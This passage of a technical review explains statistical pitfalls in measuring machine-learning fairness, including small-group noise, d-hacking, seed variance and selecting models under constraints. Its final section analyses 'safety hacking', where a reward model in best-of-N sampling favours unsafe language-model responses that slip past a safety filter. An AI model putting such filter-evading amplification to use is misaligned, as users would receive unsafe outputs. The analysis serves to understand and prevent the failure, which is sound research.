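$$E\left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (Y_k-\bar{Y})^2\right] = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (\mu_k-\bar{\mu})^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2.$$

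The last term is pure noise. With 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80% in every group, it is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, so measured accuracy would still vary between groups with a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

In simulations that divided about 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, the bias of all six measures grew as the groups became smaller. A developer who compares 15 age groups with 40 language groups could therefore conclude that a model is less fair across language groups than across age groups, even when the true variation is the same.

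An obvious correction is to estimate the noise term and subtract it, setting any negative result to zero. Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954 for another purpose. It gives a good single estimate, but Lum and colleagues found that it fails when combined with the bootstrap, a common way of putting an interval around an estimate. The bootstrap draws many new samples, with replacement, from the people already in each group and recalculates the estimate each time. The original scores already contain sampling noise, and the redrawing adds nearly as much again. If Y*_k is a redrawn score and n_k the group's size, its variance is

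$$\text{Var}(Y_k^*) = \left(2-\frac{1}{n_k}\right)\frac{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}{n_k}.$$

In the example of 100 equal groups, this is 0.0063 instead of 0.0032, so the ordinary correction removes only about half of the noise. The double-corrected estimator removes both parts:

$$\hat{M} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (Y_k^*-\bar{Y}^*)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\left(2-\frac{1}{n_k}\right)\frac{Y_k^*(1-Y_k^*)}{n_k}.$$

The next table shows how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true variance in 1,000 simulated datasets of 100 groups each. The groups' true scores either were all 80% or ranged from 10% to 90%.

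| Group sizes and true scores | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal scores | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal scores | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal scores | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal scores | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the model treated every group alike, the uncorrected intervals excluded the true value in every simulation. Drawing more resamples wouldn't have helped, because the intervals were centred on the wrong value.

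The correction also changed the conclusion on real data. The researchers trained a classifier on the Adult dataset, which covers 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, to predict who earned more than $50,000. It was 87.3% accurate on the 30% of people held out for testing. White people made up 86% of this test set, and the census category "American Indian and Eskimo" made up 0.9%, or about 130 people. The oldest age group had about 15 people. Uncorrected intervals showed a statistically significant disparity in true positive rates by race and by age. Both double-corrected intervals included zero, so neither disparity was still significant. Of the three rates they tested, the true positive rate changed most, which makes sense because it is calculated from only the high earners in each group.

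If the interval for a disparity includes zero, the model could be fair or could have a modest disparity, and we can't tell which from these data. The smallest groups may have too few examples for us to detect even a large disparity.

The correction is also of limited help in choosing between models. The noise term depends mainly on group sizes, which are the same for every candidate, so the correction subtracts nearly the same amount from similar models and hardly changes their ranking. A candidate that ranked first because its measured disparity was low by chance is still selected. Its reported disparity may even become less accurate, because the search has already pushed the measured value down and the correction lowers it again.

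### Calibration error in small groups

A model that outputs a risk instead of a decision is well calibrated if, among the people to whom it assigns a 30% risk, about 30% have the outcome. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts people into bins by predicted risk, compares the average prediction in each bin with the actual share of outcomes, and averages the absolute differences, so errors again can't cancel. Suppose everyone in a bin has a true risk of 30%, exactly as the model predicts. The average measured error is still 11 percentage points with 10 people in the bin, and 2.6 with 200.

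A model that is equally well calibrated for everyone can look worse calibrated for a small group. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues, 2023) found this in models that detect skin cancer from photographs. The dataset had about 20 times as many images of light skin as of dark skin, and the models appeared better calibrated for light-skinned patients on several measures. The difference disappeared when the researchers cut the light-skinned test group to the size of the dark-skinned one.

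Shrinking a sample also makes a real difference harder to detect, so the researchers checked their explanation on a million artificial cases whose true risks they knew. Perfectly calibrated predictions still had a higher measured error on a tenth of the test data than on all of it. The effect faded as they made the predictions worse. The effect is therefore most misleading for models that developers have recalibrated, as is now common.

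A developer can avoid this bias by giving all groups equal test samples or by using an unbiased estimator, as *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) recommends. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) introduces an estimator that is much less sensitive to sample size and tests it on a model that predicts reoffending by young people in Catalonia. The dataset had 4,652 people, a fifth of them in the test set. The estimator reduced the bias, but results for the small groups were still noisy. Even after the researchers dropped every group with fewer than 100 test cases, the uncertainty was too great to judge whether the model was fair.

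They also tested a model for predicting depression on about 160,000 people from a national registry, looking only at groups of at least 2,000. The model showed clear disparities, with ROC AUC, a measure of how well it ranks cases, ranging from about 0.60 to 0.75 across groups. Calibration also tended to be worse in the smaller groups. Some disparities in small groups are real, and a developer who attributes them all to noise will miss the real ones.

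### How the smallest cell limits what a fairness score can guarantee

A model can also overfit to fairness during training if the training procedure penalises disparity on the training data. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived a limit on how much higher disparity can be, on average, on new data than on the training data. They compared the training value with the average value on new samples of the same size. Small samples inflate both values, so the difference isolates the overfitting.

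They begin with how much the score can change if one person in the data is replaced by another. For demographic parity between groups of sizes n_0 and n_1, the largest possible change is

$$\frac{1}{n_0+2} + \frac{1}{n_1+2}.$$

The 2s prevent division by zero when a group is empty. Equalized odds also splits each group by outcome, which makes four cells. The researchers add the gap in true positive rates to the gap in false positive rates, and the largest possible change in this sum is

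$$\frac{2}{n_{\min}+2},$$

where n_min is the size of the smallest cell. For the lender with 40 people in its smallest cell, replacing one applicant could move the score by up to 0.048. With four cells of 2,500 each, the most it could move would be 0.0008.

The second ingredient is how closely the model depends on the particular people in the data. The bound measures this by the mutual information I(W;S) between the model W and the dataset S, which is zero if the data had no influence on the model. In its simplest form, for n people, the bound on the average difference is

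$$\sqrt{2n \cdot E\left[\frac{1}{(n_{\min}+2)^2}\right] \cdot I(W;S)}.$$

For the same mutual information, the lender's bound is about 60 times as high as it would be if the 10,000 people were split equally among four cells.

The theorem covers any procedure that turns data into a model, so it also applies to choosing one of K finished models on a validation set. The choice can reveal at most ln K of information about the data. With 100 candidates and 10,000 people, the bound is about 0.12 for four equal cells and about 7.2 when the smallest cell has 40 people. The two gaps can't add up to more than 2, so a bound of 7.2 rules nothing out. It also doesn't show that the actual error is large. The bound is very loose for uneven data because it is calculated as if any of the 10,000 people could shift the score as much as one of the 40.

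The researchers used tighter versions of the bound in experiments on the COMPAS and Adult datasets, with each result combining 1,050 training runs. On COMPAS, every training method they tried had a higher disparity on new data than on its training data, especially with few training cases. For some methods designed to improve fairness, this gap was up to twice as large as for ordinary training. The bounds followed the measured gaps closely, at least for the two-group comparisons they tested.

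They also tried a simple remedy, drawing half of every training batch from each group. These are the demographic parity gaps on COMPAS test data, by gender, for three fairness methods.

| Training method | 250 cases, unbalanced → balanced | 2,500 cases, unbalanced → balanced |
|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 0.056 → 0.042 | 0.026 → 0.003 |
| HSIC | 0.101 → 0.059 | 0.098 → 0.008 |
| Prejudice Remover | 0.128 → 0.106 | 0.136 → 0.126 |

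Balancing helped every method, but with 2,500 cases the reduction in the gap ranged from 7% to 92%. For the first two methods, the reduction was far larger with more data, when overfitting should have been less of a problem. Balanced batches may therefore work mainly by giving the fairness penalty a steadier signal during training, and less by narrowing the difference between training and test results. They add no new people to the smaller group, so they can't make its validation score more precise.

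### Finer subgroups find more harm and more noise

Comparing only large groups, such as all men with all women, avoids small subgroups but can hide serious disparities. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 90% for white men and Black women, and 70% for white women and Black men. If the four groups have equal numbers of positive cases, the rate is 80% for men, women, white people and Black people alike, and the 20-point gap is visible only when the groups are split by both race and sex.

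The number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes used to define them. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which makes 2,592 subgroups. A validation set of 10,000 people would have an average of about four people in each. If a subgroup has only one member, the model's accuracy on it is either 0% or 100%, which is almost no evidence of how the model would treat similar people.

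In one setup, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) trains on 4,522 people from the Adult dataset, divided into 228 subgroups that average 20 people and five positive cases each. With five positive cases, a subgroup's measured true positive rate can only change in steps of 20 percentage points. If all 228 subgroups had exactly five positive cases and an underlying true positive rate of 80%, there would be a 79% chance that at least one had a measured rate of 20% or lower. A developer who selected models by their worst-group score would therefore be choosing largely by chance.

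One response, proposed by Kearns and colleagues in 2018, is to weight each disparity by the subgroup's share of the population. This makes the measure easier to estimate, but Himmelreich and colleagues object that it lowers the standard for small groups. If the limit is 0.01, the weighted disparity for a subgroup that makes up less than 1% of the data can never exceed it, even if the model is wrong about every member and right about everyone else. The weighting can also discourage data collection. A model that is 15% accurate for a subgroup and 85% accurate overall passes when the subgroup is 1% of the data, because the weighted disparity is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the subgroup's share rises to 2%, the weighted disparity becomes 0.014 and the same model fails.

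They suggest requiring each group to reach a minimum score, instead of requiring equal scores, and using a confidence interval to judge whether it does. If a model approves 28 of the 40 people in the lender's subgroup, the 90% interval for its true positive rate runs from about 58% to 82%. An optimist would pass the model for any minimum up to 82%, because the data can't rule out a rate that high. A pessimist would pass it only if the minimum were below 58%. When data are scarce, the optimist's rule makes it easy for a model to pass, while the pessimist's rule can fail a good model. Both rules apply the same minimum to every group, unlike the weighted measure. The choice between them depends on which mistake would do more harm.

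Ignoring the uncertainty can also make a model's predictions much worse. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* tests a training method that penalises a disparity only to the extent that it stands out from sampling noise. On a German credit dataset with 500 training cases, almost no disparity stood out, so even with a strong fairness penalty, log loss stayed at about 0.53, the same as with ordinary training. Without the noise threshold, the method also penalised disparities that might not exist, and log loss rose to about 0.69, which is what a model would get by assigning everyone a 50% risk.

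The paper acknowledges a drawback of the threshold. If a real disparity in a small subgroup never stands out from the noise, the method does little to reduce it. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the range of disparities too small to detect at a given subgroup size a "no-power zone". Disparities affecting the smallest subgroups are the most likely to fall within it.

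Better estimators can shrink this zone. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) develops some for risk models and applies them to COVID-19 predictions. The estimates were useful for the Black or African American group, although it had only 11 false negatives. For the American Indian or Alaska Native group, the confidence intervals were still too wide to be useful.

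## Fairness gains that disappear on another split or seed

A developer can check a fairness gain by measuring it again on different people or after retraining the model. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) did this in *D-Hacking* with models trained to treat men and women alike. D-hacking is short for discrimination hacking and alludes to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one looks statistically significant. A company d-hacks when it tries many models and reports the one with the least disparity on its own sample, whether or not it means to mislead anyone.

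### Ten splits of the same data

The researchers compared decision trees, logistic regression, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and support vector machines (which fit the boundary that best separates two classes) on two datasets. HMDA held 2,754 mortgage applications from Boston, and the other dataset held 1,000 German credit records. For each type of model, they split the data at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, trained a model with a Fairlearn method that reduces the demographic parity difference, and measured that difference on the test data. They repeated this with ten different splits.

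For each of the four types, the table shows the average disparity over the ten splits and the disparity on the split where logistic regression did best.

| Model type | Mortgages, average | Mortgages, that split | German credit, average | German credit, that split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.61% | 12.79% | 8.92% | 6.27% |
| Logistic regression | 20.08% | 6.74% | 9.22% | 0.80% |
| Random forest | 9.47% | 10.92% | 8.59% | 3.59% |
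| Support vector machine | 9.01% | 8.40% | 8.13% | 5.01% |

Logistic regression had the highest average disparity on both datasets, but on its best split it looked like the fairest choice. On the mortgage data, its accuracy was 92.56% on that split and 92.27% on average, so accuracy didn't show that the split was unusual. A lender who ran only that split would have picked a model type with about twice the average disparity of the others.

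The same thing happened with neural networks. Of four network designs, the one with the highest average disparity on the mortgage data (10.78%) had the lowest disparity on its best split (0.69%). It also happened with a training method that protects combinations of attributes as well as single ones. Over five splits of the German data, logistic regression had the highest average disparity of the four model types (9.85%) but the lowest on the first split (0.85%).

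The lowest of ten noisy measurements is too low on average. On the German data, chance alone could produce the minimum of 0.80%. Each test set had 200 people. If 60 of them were women and a model approved 70% of each sex, its measured disparity would still average 5.6 points. The chance of getting 0.8 points or less at least once in ten tries would be about 60% for that model and about 40% for a model with a true disparity of 8 points. So the minimum is weak evidence that a model is fair. The four averages, which range from 8.13% to 9.22%, are also too close together to show which type is the least fair.

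Sampling error is a less convincing explanation for the mortgage result. Suppose each test set had 110 women and 441 men, and every model approved 70% of the women and 90% of the men. The lowest of ten measured disparities would then average about 13%, and the chance of one as low as 6.74% would be only about 2%. The models probably differed, since each was trained on a different set of applicants, and the one from the best split may really have been fairer than the others.

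Black and colleagues never measured that model on fresh data, so the experiment can't show how fair it was. The 20.08% average is what a developer should expect from training logistic regression this way, not a second measurement of the winning model. The experiment shows that one split can reverse the ranking of model types, so anyone who reports a single split can choose which ranking to present.

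### Another county, another state

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the population. They trained and tested mortgage models on applications from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then applied them to a more rural part of the Boston area. They also trained models to predict incomes in California and applied them in Tennessee. The table shows how disparity changed.

| Model type | Suffolk County → rural area | California → Tennessee |
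|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.81% → 12.07% | 7.83% → 10.22% |
| Logistic regression | 8.69% → 30.63% | 3.52% → 9.66% |
| Random forest | 1.02% → 5.94% | 8.81% → 12.74% |
| Support vector machine | 1.12% → 2.68% | 3.26% → 11.48% |

In both cases, the model that looked fairest at first was not the fairest in the new population. This is weak evidence, because that model's initial lead was only 0.1 points in Suffolk County and 0.3 in California, on a single split. More strikingly, disparity rose in all eight comparisons, including for models that nobody would have selected, so selection bias can't be the main cause. The mortgage models also became more accurate in the new area. Logistic regression's accuracy rose from 81.89% to 91.82% while its disparity more than tripled. Fairness can change with the population even when a developer has measured it correctly, a problem that other studies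 examine directly.

### A duty to look for a fairer model

These results matter legally because American discrimination law can reward a company for finding a fairer model. Under the disparate impact doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, a policy that serves a business need can still be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative exists. Some scholars want to go further and require companies to search for such alternatives among the models they could build.

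The best argument for such a duty is that equally accurate models can make their mistakes on different people. A lender that keeps the first accurate model it trains may therefore turn people away for no business reason. The lender can train and compare alternatives at little expense, but rejected applicants can't do this themselves because they have neither the data nor the model.

Such alternatives seem to be common. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) trained models to predict which low-income Americans had public health insurance. They varied nine design decisions, such as which features to use and how to group ages, giving 61,440 combinations. Most of the models performed about equally well, but their equalized odds differences by race ranged from 0 to 1. The correlation between performance and unfairness was only 0.149, so a developer could apparently have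 improved fairness a great deal with little loss of performance.

But some of that variation had little to do with how a model would treat people. The researchers' choice to balance the training and test sets by race, outcome, both or neither accounted for 37.5% of the variance, more than any other source. The interaction between that choice and the cutoff for a positive prediction accounted for another 31.3%.

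The statistical worry is that a company could satisfy the duty with a lucky score. Suppose a lender trains ten equally accurate models whose true disparities average 10 points and keeps the one with the lowest measured disparity. The table compares two cases, assuming normally distributed values and independent errors.

| Spread of true disparities (standard deviation) | Measurement error (standard deviation) | Winner's measured disparity | Winner's true disparity |
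|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2 points | 3.1 points | 4.5 points |
| 2 points | 4 points | 3.1 points | 8.6 points |

In both cases the lender can report that it cut disparity from 10 points to about 3. Applicants get most of that improvement in the first case but almost none in the second, where the lender may stop searching because it believes it has solved the problem.

Black and colleagues support using the variation between models to find fairer ones, but they want companies to prove that the gains are real. Their legal argument starts from what courts already require of plaintiffs, who must choose a suitable comparison group and show that the disparity is large enough to matter and unlikely to be due to chance. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court also required "robust causality", meaning that the plaintiff must identify the policy that caused the disparity. These rules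 protect companies from claims based on a fluke in the data. Black and colleagues argue that a company's claim that its model is fair should face comparable scrutiny, because it can also rest on a fluke.

They found no such requirement in the federal AI guidance of the time. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for robust evaluations, mainly in connection with safety. NIST, the federal standards agency, defined robustness in its risk framework as maintaining performance under varied circumstances, but didn't apply the idea to fairness. Their survey of the law ends in early 2024, so it doesn't cover later changes in federal policy.

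A company would need to know how much evidence is enough before it could rely on a fairer model in court. But courts have never fixed a level of statistical significance that plaintiffs must reach, and the Supreme Court has left the matter to be judged case by case.

### Tuning fairness on held-out data

The mortgage experiment changed the split but didn't tune fairness on a validation set. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) came closer to doing so in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, where they penalised unfairness on held-out data during training. They used held-out data because large networks fit their training data so well that they look accurate, and therefore fair, for every group in it.

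They first tested this on about 223,000 chest X-rays, using three penalties. The gap below is the difference in ROC AUC between men and women, averaged over five medical conditions.

| Penalty on held-out data | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Equalized odds | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Disparate impact | 0.008 | 0.054 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that the networks overfitted the penalty, but the table only partly supports this. Overfitting should have reduced the validation gap while the test gap grew, but the validation gap grew too. Part of the reason, as the researchers acknowledge, is that the penalties acted on quantities other than AUC and were poor proxies for it. The validation gap was also already tiny, which left little room for improvement. The test set had only 234 images, so differences of a few hundredths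 in its gaps may well be noise.

Their face recognition results are mixed as well. A mild penalty on held-out images reduced the difference in test accuracy between men and women from 4.8 to 4.3 points. A stronger penalty raised it to 6.0 points and made the system less accurate for everyone.

A different method failed much more clearly. The researchers changed the training objective so that the network had to separate women's faces from one another by a wider margin. The accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points on validation photographs but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 on test photographs, where accuracy for women fell from 90.7% to 85.7%. With a smaller network, the gap likewise fell from 7.3 to 3.9 points in validation but rose from 4.6 to 5.6 in the test.

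The validation photographs were new, but the people in them also appeared in the training set. The test set contained only people who were not in the training set. The network had learned to tell particular women apart, and this didn't help it with other women. More validation photographs of the same people would not have revealed the problem.

Some fairness gains in the same study did carry over to the test set. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled 30% of the men's training photographs, the gap in the larger network fell from 6.3 to 1.9 points in validation and from 4.2 to 3.1 on the test set. Women's test accuracy rose by 1.1 points, and men's stayed the same. In the smaller network, the gap fell by 5.2 points in validation and 1.6 on the test set. In both networks, the reduction for new people was between a quarter and a third of the reduction in validation. On the X-rays, mislabelling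 had erratic effects on fairness and made the models less accurate.

The results of Cruz and colleagues are also evidence that fairness gains from tuning don't always disappear. Their gain on bank applications held up fully on test data. The dataset was large, and the test applicants came from the same source as the validation applicants.

### Retraining with another seed

Fairness can also change when a developer retrains a model on the same data with a different random seed. The seed determines the network's starting parameters and the order of the training examples. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) separated these two effects in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*. They trained a small network to predict which Californians earned more than $50,000, and measured fairness as the average of the gaps between men and women in true and false positive rates.

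One set of 50 runs differed only in their starting parameters. Their fairness scores rose and fell together from one epoch (a full pass over the training data) to the next, with an average correlation of 0.94. Another 50 runs differed only in the order of the training examples, and the correlation dropped to 0.04. Two other datasets gave similar results, so almost all of the variation in fairness came from the order of the data.

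The fairness score kept changing long after accuracy had stabilized, even when the researchers extended one run from 300 epochs to 3,000. The examples seen most recently in training had the strongest influence, and the smallest subgroup, women with high incomes, was the most sensitive to them. The share of people whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice as high in that subgroup as in any other.

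The scores from successive epochs of one run had much the same spread as the final scores of 200 separate runs. Ganesh and colleagues recommend using the spread across epochs to estimate the variation between runs without retraining the model dozens of times. The same spread also makes it easy to select a lucky result from a single run. A developer who saves the network after each of 200 epochs and keeps the fairest copy has compared 200 candidates, though they may report only one training run.

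These differences between copies are at least partly real. The researchers took the order of examples that had led to the best fairness on validation data and used it to train other, already trained networks a little further. Within one epoch, those networks became similarly fair on test data, while the worst order made them similarly unfair. In this case, a choice made on validation data transferred to the test set.

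A fairness score from a lucky seed can therefore be accurate for the model the developer tested but wrong for a retrained version. A bank that retrains its model every month gets a new order of examples each time, which changes the model's fairness. Ganesh and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Amir, van de Meent and Wallace, who tested methods for reducing bias in models that read clinical notes. They found no statistically significant improvement once they accounted for random seeds.

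Ganesh (2023), in *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, compared 65 networks trained with different seeds and settings to predict a person's gender from a photograph. Overall accuracy ranged only from 92.05% to 93.17%. For Asian people the range was about three times as wide, at 3.24 points, and the seed mattered more than any other setting. For older Asian people, accuracy ranged from 88.46% to 98.08%.

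That last range is wide, but it may rest on very few photographs. The two percentages are exactly what 46 and 51 correct answers out of 52 would give. If the test set had 52 photographs of older Asian people, the best of the 65 networks classified only five more correctly than the worst. A developer who chose the best one would then have little reason to expect it to do better on other people in this group.

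Ganesh also tested whether selecting on several scores at once gives more predictable models. The study kept only networks that ranked in the top half on four measures, including accuracy for Asian people, and then scored them on four related measures not used in the selection. The remaining networks varied less in their accuracy for people aged 59 and over and under a stronger attack. They varied as much as before on a different set of photographs and with a different kind of noise. The narrower ranges are only modest evidence, because a smaller set of models will usually have a smaller range.

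### Choosing the metric, the groups or the test

A lucky split or seed can mislead an honest developer. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes how a dishonest developer could get a good score on purpose by choosing which groups or which metric to report.

One example of how the choice of groups affects fairness results uses a US survey of medical spending and a model that predicts how much health care people use. The survey has 134 yes-or-no attributes that could define a group. At a 5% significance level, about seven of them would show a disparity by chance even if the model treated everyone alike. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of attributes tested, which widens each confidence interval. Before the correction, the model had statistically significant racial disparities in true positive rate (12.1 points), error rate (6.4 points) and rate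 of positive predictions (8.4 points). After the correction, only the disparity in the rate of positive predictions was still significant.

The correction guards against people who search for discrimination until they find some, but it can also help a company hide discrimination. If the company tests race alone, all three disparities are significant, but if it adds 133 irrelevant attributes, only one remains significant. The analyst therefore needs to finalize the list of groups before seeing any results.

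The choice of metric can matter even more. In a simulation, Meding and Hagendorff made a model 70 percentage points more accurate for one group than for another, yet three of their twelve metrics, including demographic parity, showed no bias. In the medical survey, four of the metrics indicated a bias against white people and the other eight a bias against Black people.

More data would not settle such a disagreement, because all the scores can be correct. The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white ones to have received a medium or high risk score. The program's developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. When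 overall reoffending rates differ between groups, a program generally can't meet both standards. Meding and Hagendorff don't accuse either side of fairness hacking, but the dispute shows that whether a program looks fair can depend on the metric.

Researchers calculate equalized odds in several ways, so naming the metric doesn't fully specify it. *SPARC* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2024) defines it for medical data as the amount of information that a patient's group gives about the prediction once the true diagnosis is known. A score of 0.05 under that definition doesn't mean the same thing as a gap of 0.05 between two rates.

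Simson and colleagues showed how much a fairness score can change when the metric and the model stay fixed. They scored each of their 61,440 insurance models in 28 ways. Each evaluation compared either every racial group separately or white people with everyone else, kept or left out small groups that were missing from the training data, and used one of seven test populations, such as the whole test set, only US citizens or only Los Angeles County. For 94.51% of the models, the equalized odds difference varied by at least 0.9 on its scale from 0 to 1. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another.

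Small groups probably account for much of this range. When the researchers compared racial groups separately, the score was the largest gap between any two groups. The smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data, so a test set of 30,000 people would include about three of its members, and one wrong prediction could push the score close to 1. Merging all minorities into one group removes that noise, but it can hide real harm to one of them. A developer could have an honest reason for either choice, and so can easily defend whichever gives the better score.

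Simson and colleagues propose a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers list every reasonable combination of decisions and report the results for all of them. A reader could then see all 28 scores and judge whether the favourable one was typical.

Testing a model on fresh data can show that its good result was luck, whatever the developer intended. It is less likely to show that the developer chose a convenient metric or grouping, because the model may well score just as highly on it again. It also cannot show intent, since a developer who ran one split and got a good result would report the same number as one who ran ten and discarded nine. Black and colleagues therefore suggest requiring companies to record the analyses they ran before choosing a model, and to commit in advance to how they will test it for fairness.

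## Choosing under a fairness or safety constraint

A company can set its fairness test before the search begins, for example by accepting only models with a measured gap of at most 5 points and then choosing the most accurate of them. This prevents it from later picking a metric that makes its model look fair, but applying the limit is still a selection step. Some models pass because they are fair and others because sampling error made their gap look smaller than it is, so the most accurate model that passes could be either kind.

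### How many passing models are unfair

Suppose a search produces 1,000 configurations. 100 of them have a true gap of 2 points, which we can call fair, and 900 have a true gap of 10. The standard error of each measured gap is 7 points, which is what a lender would get if its smaller group had about 33 people who would repay. If errors are normally distributed, a model with true gap δ passes a mark of m points with probability

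$$\Phi\left(\frac{m-\delta}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-m-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where σ is the standard error and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With a mark of 5 points, this is 0.666 − 0.159 = 0.507 for a fair model and 0.238 − 0.016 = 0.222 for an unfair one. About 51 fair models and 199 unfair ones pass, so four in five of the passing models are unfair. The test has reduced the unfair share only from 90% to 80%.

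| Standard error | Pass mark | Fair models that pass | Unfair models that pass | Unfair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 5 points | 51 | 199 | 80% |
| 7 points | 2 points | 22 | 75 | 78% |
| 3.5 points | 5 points | 78 | 69 | 47% |
| 3.5 points | 2 points | 37 | 10 | 21% |
| 1.75 points | 5 points | 96 | 2 | 2% |

A stricter threshold hardly helps when the standard error is 7 points. Even a measured gap of zero is weak evidence of fairness, so on average at least 77% of the passing models will be unfair, however strict the threshold. The stricter threshold also rejects 78 of the 100 fair models.

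More data helps much more than a stricter threshold, but halving the standard error takes four times as many people from the smaller group. Once the lender has that data, a stricter threshold becomes useful too.

These counts are averages over many possible validation sets. Since all the candidates are tested on the same 33 people, the number of unfair models that pass in any one search may be far above or below 199.

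### When unfairness buys accuracy

What happens next depends on whether unfair models tend to be more accurate. In *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020) trained models to predict reoffending. Among their random forests, giving up 2 points of accuracy (from 69% to 67%) could reduce unfairness by about 8 points. The fair and unfair models in the example above also differ by 8 points of unfairness, so we can assume that the unfair ones are on average 2 points more accurate. Suppose 51 fair and 199 unfair models have passed, and accuracy within each set is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points.

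| Average accuracy of the unfair models | Chance that the most accurate passing model is unfair |
|---|---|
| 2 points below the fair models | 19% |
| Same as the fair models | 80% |
| 2 points above the fair models | 99% |

If less fair models are more accurate, the final choice is almost always a false pass, whereas the same step removes most false passes if fairer models are more accurate. Simson and colleagues found only a weak tendency for better-performing models to be less fair, so the results of many searches may fall between the last two rows.

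A false pass can also misdirect the rest of a search. Perrone and colleagues' method, FairBO, is a form of Bayesian optimisation that rates each untried configuration λ by

$$\text{cEI}(\lambda) = \text{EI}(\lambda) \cdot P(c(\lambda) \le \epsilon).$$

EI is the expected improvement in performance, c is the unfairness and ε is the limit. The method measures improvement from the best-performing configuration so far that meets the limit. If that configuration met the limit by chance and is accurate because it is unfair, a truly fair configuration with slightly lower accuracy has little expected improvement, and the search is unlikely to try it.

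Models trained to meet a fairness limit can also fail it on new data. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) warns that a model that meets a limit on its training data will probably violate it slightly on new data from the same source. This makes sense if meeting the limit by a wider margin would lower accuracy, because training then stops just inside the limit, and a slightly worse result on new data is enough to cross it. The paper recommends enforcing the limit on separate validation data, which improved results in its experiments, but a developer can still overfit to that data.

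*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) shows how much the amount of data matters. In six of seven experiments, training with constraints reduced violations on test data. The exception was the Adult census dataset, where one version of the method had much lower violations than an unconstrained model in training and validation, but neither lower violations nor lower error on the test data. The constraint for Black people was based on 345 positive training examples and only 42 positive validation examples. In another experiment, with 16 regional constraints, some based on very little data, violations ranged from 0 to 0.095 in training and from 0.075 to 0.19 on the test data.

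One remedy is to require a confidence bound on the metric, not just the estimate, to meet the limit. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) does this with calibration data held out from the search.

### A safety filter followed by a reward model

Language-model developers often use the same two steps to choose a response. The system samples N responses to a prompt, discards those that a learned safety filter rates as unsafe, and returns the one that a learned reward model scores highest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyse this procedure in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, and use "safety hacking" to mean returning a response that passes the filter but is unsafe. Safety hacking requires contamination, meaning that the filter lets some unsafe responses through. If the reward model favours those responses over safe ones,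 amplification can make safety hacking much more common.

To see when amplification occurs, pick a reward score t. Let Ψ_A(t) be the probability that a sampled response is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let Ψ_B(t) be the probability that it is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above t. The system must return an unsafe response if at least one unsafe response that passed scores above t and no safe one does. This gives a lower bound:

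$$P(\text{unsafe}) \ge (1-\Psi_A(t))^N - (1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t))^N.$$

Suppose no safe response scores above t, but 1% of all samples are unsafe, pass the filter and score above t. The bound is then 1 − 0.99^N, which is 0.63 for 100 samples and 0.99 for 500.

In general, the chance of returning an unsafe response approaches 100% as the number of samples N grows if there are reward thresholds t_N for which the expected number of safe responses above the threshold, NΨ_A(t_N), shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones, NΨ_B(t_N), grows without limit. This can happen even if the filter rarely makes mistakes. For example, if a share ε of all responses are unsafe, pass the filter and always outscore the safe ones, about 3/ε samples give a 95% chance of an unsafe result. The average errors of the filter and the reward model can both be tiny in such a case, so a developer can't rule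 it out by checking average accuracy.

In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of responses were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the rest were correctly rejected. The unsafe responses that passed had a lower true reward than the safe ones (0.2 against 0.8), but the error in their reward scores was five times as variable. The share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. When the error was equally variable for both groups, the unsafe share fell to zero by 32 samples, so a large number of samples doesn't cause the problem on its own.

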